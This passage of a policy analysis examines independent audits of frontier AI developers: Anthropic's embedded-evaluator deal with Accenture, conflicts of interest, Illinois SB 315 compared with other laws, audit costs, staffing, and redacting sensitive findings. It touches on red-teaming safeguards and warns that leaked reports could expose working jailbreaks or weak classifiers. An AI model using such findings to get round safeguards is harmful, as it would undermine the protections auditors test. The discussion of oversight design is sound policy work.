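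On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic, which is the tie most relevant to cyber misuse. If Faculty recommended stricter limits on security work, those limits might make its parent company's product less useful.

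More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day of the announcement. They wrote that independent evaluators should not belong to AI companies, have "other significant commercial business with them" or accept payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture fails the second condition by any ordinary reading.

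Anthropic has replied to part of the criticism. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would use its own funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks. A second evaluator without commercial ties would be a real check because it could contradict Accenture. But pooled funding would not end the joint sales business, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy no matter who pays for the evaluation.

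David Sacks, a former White House adviser, doubts that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work. Personal ties are probably unavoidable in a field this small, but they threaten independence less than a contract would, because METR would not lose income if Anthropic disliked a report.

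### What the laws require

Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The table compares it with the other texts.

| Text | Who it covers | Outside examination | Start | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yearly audit of compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks | January 2028 | A redacted public report; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
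| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that audit AI | Framework for outside assessments; state register of auditors | Probably January 2027 for SB 813 | Left to other laws |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No required audit | January 2027 | No audit finding; the same maximum fines as Illinois for breaking other duties |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No yearly audit; the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | Commission's power to fine since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
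| White House accord | Six companies that signed | External auditor | Signed September 2026 | No legal penalty |

New York's bill once contained a similar audit requirement. Its sponsors lost that requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

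The Illinois law lets auditors see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The report must name the people who did the work, explain their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest.

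The Act does not define "financial interest." Accenture could audit Anthropic despite their joint business if the term covers only shares and loans, but not if it also covers income from that business. The developer chooses the auditor, and the Act creates no body to inspect the auditor's work. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but there are no agreed standards yet for auditing AI safeguards.

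A larger weakness is that a developer can pass the audit by following an undemanding framework. A developer has to publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with this part of the Act, which includes following the framework. The Act sets no minimum blocking rate and no budget for red-teaming, so Khan's objection to OpenAI's proposal applies here too.

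The Act also copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer's framework could comply with the law without covering intruders who direct each step themselves. An auditor would examine account monitoring for such intruders only if the developer had included it in the framework, and the developer could remove it the next year if it published a justification.

The Illinois Act's framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, but the first auditors will still have frameworks to examine because California has required the largest developers to publish them since January 2026. Penalties, incident reporting and frameworks are otherwise similar in all three states, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. Illinois also adds a requirement that large developers let employees report concerns anonymously and send them monthly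 updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could compare those reports with what managers said.

California has started by setting rules for auditors, in two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let a state agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise, according to the committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. A register would help an Illinois developer find a qualified auditor, but it could mislead customers if the state listed auditors without checking their work.

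European law relies more on the regulator. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. The Code requires that these evaluators get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the word. A developer could call access appropriate whether it gave an evaluator an ordinary account for a week or the model's internal activations for three months.

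In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have external auditors. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as a law, but it might still have some legal effect because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an audit it never had would risk FTC action, though one that hired a lenient auditor would probably be safe.

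### What a bad report would cost

An Illinois auditor who finds a material deviation must describe it and give the developer's explanation. The auditor may also recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to accept them. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the state cannot use the audit to block a model's release.

In the earlier example, the developer would save $5 million a year by leaving one route without the newest classifier. With a 50% chance of discovery, the largest first fine adds an expected cost of only $500,000. Several violations could bring several fines, but these fines alone would still be a weak deterrent. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the highest European fine would be $300 million, which is enough to deter this, but European law doesn't require a yearly audit that would reveal the gap.

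The two laws might reinforce each other. Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and European officials can read both. In response to a finding, an insurer could also raise the developer's premium or a bank could cancel its contract. These consequences depend on how much of the finding is left unredacted.

Illinois also fines developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that takes three hours to review a serious warning is in breach if it promised a review within an hour, but not if it promised only a "timely" one. A legal minimum would reduce this incentive because it would apply however vaguely a developer worded its promises.

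### Whether there are enough auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understand. By that standard, a full audit of a company with thousands of engineers would need a very large staff.

An audit limited to cyber misuse would need fewer people. The sample plan for eight controls came to about three people's work for a year per developer, or 15 people for five developers. If six testers also spent 100 hours each on every major release, and each developer released a model every 110 days, the testing would take about 10,000 hours a year, or roughly six more full-time people. Using three competing teams on each release would raise the number of testers to 18 and the total to 33 people. That is still a small profession, but its members would need rare skills, and the developers would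 compete to hire them.

Money is unlikely to be the main limit, at least if Anthropic and Accenture invest the $2 billion they expect to. Strict independence is a harder problem because it reduces the number of eligible auditors. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its partnership with Anthropic, so the letter's rule would probably exclude Accenture from auditing either company. Other large consultancies may have similar ties. Barring them would leave government institutes, non-profits and small specialist companies, which have good testers but fewer people to check contracts, access lists and board minutes.

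One solution is to divide the work. An accounting firm with no AI business could check whether logs are complete and staff followed procedures, and an institute or non-profit could test the classifier by attacking it. If governments ran the assessments, as Khan suggests, they would have to pay enough to keep the staff, but 33 salaries cost little compared with one large ransomware attack.

### Sensitive findings

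A leaked audit report could help attackers if it described a working jailbreak or named a reseller with an outdated classifier, and the leak might do more harm than the audit prevented. An auditor that worked for several developers would also hold records of their weaknesses in one place, which would make it an attractive target for state hackers.

Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers that reach the state from public records requests. These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they make the auditor harder to check. Financial inspectors rely on an auditor's working papers to see what the auditor did. If an AI developer's auditor leaves without working papers, a later inspector may have only the report. The developer could instead keep the papers in sealed storage,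 log every access, and open them only to the auditor and an official inspector.

The Act lets the developer decide what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and requires it to describe the redactions where it safely can. DLA Piper notes that state officials have no explicit right to see the original. They can therefore receive a report with its most serious finding redacted and have no easy way to judge the reason. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact an embedded evaluator's finding just because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

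Secrecy should also have a time limit where possible. Naming a reseller that uses an old classifier is dangerous until the reseller updates it, after which the public can safely learn how long the gap lasted. A jailbreak's exact wording may stay dangerous for longer because it might work on other models. A regulator with the full report could require publication once the danger had passed. The auditor could also state whether the redacted version gives a fair impression of the original.

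### Developers outside the law's reach

The Illinois audit requirement does not apply to developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, or to those whose models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, however dangerous the model is. A foreign company that publishes an open-weight model may be above both limits and still ignore the requirement, because Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or customers there. Attackers can choose the model with the weakest controls, and it may well come from one of these developers.

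European law reaches further, since it applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU and its threshold is a tenth of the computing power. Its exemptions for open models do not cover models that pose systemic risk. But fining the developer or removing the model from the European market would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Supporters of audits can answer that attackers first get access to the most capable models through the companies these laws cover. If comparable open models arrive four to seven months later, better safeguards at those companies still give defenders that long to prepare. Under the Illinois Act, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly available elsewhere, but another AI model does not qualify as that other source. A developer therefore cannot leave a danger out of its framework merely because an open-weight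 model would give the same answer.

This reply is weaker for the models that first caused alarm. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview by the middle of 2027, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois start in January 2028, too late to protect any lead that developers had in 2026. The audits could still help with models released in 2028 if companies and auditors agree before then on what a good safeguard is.
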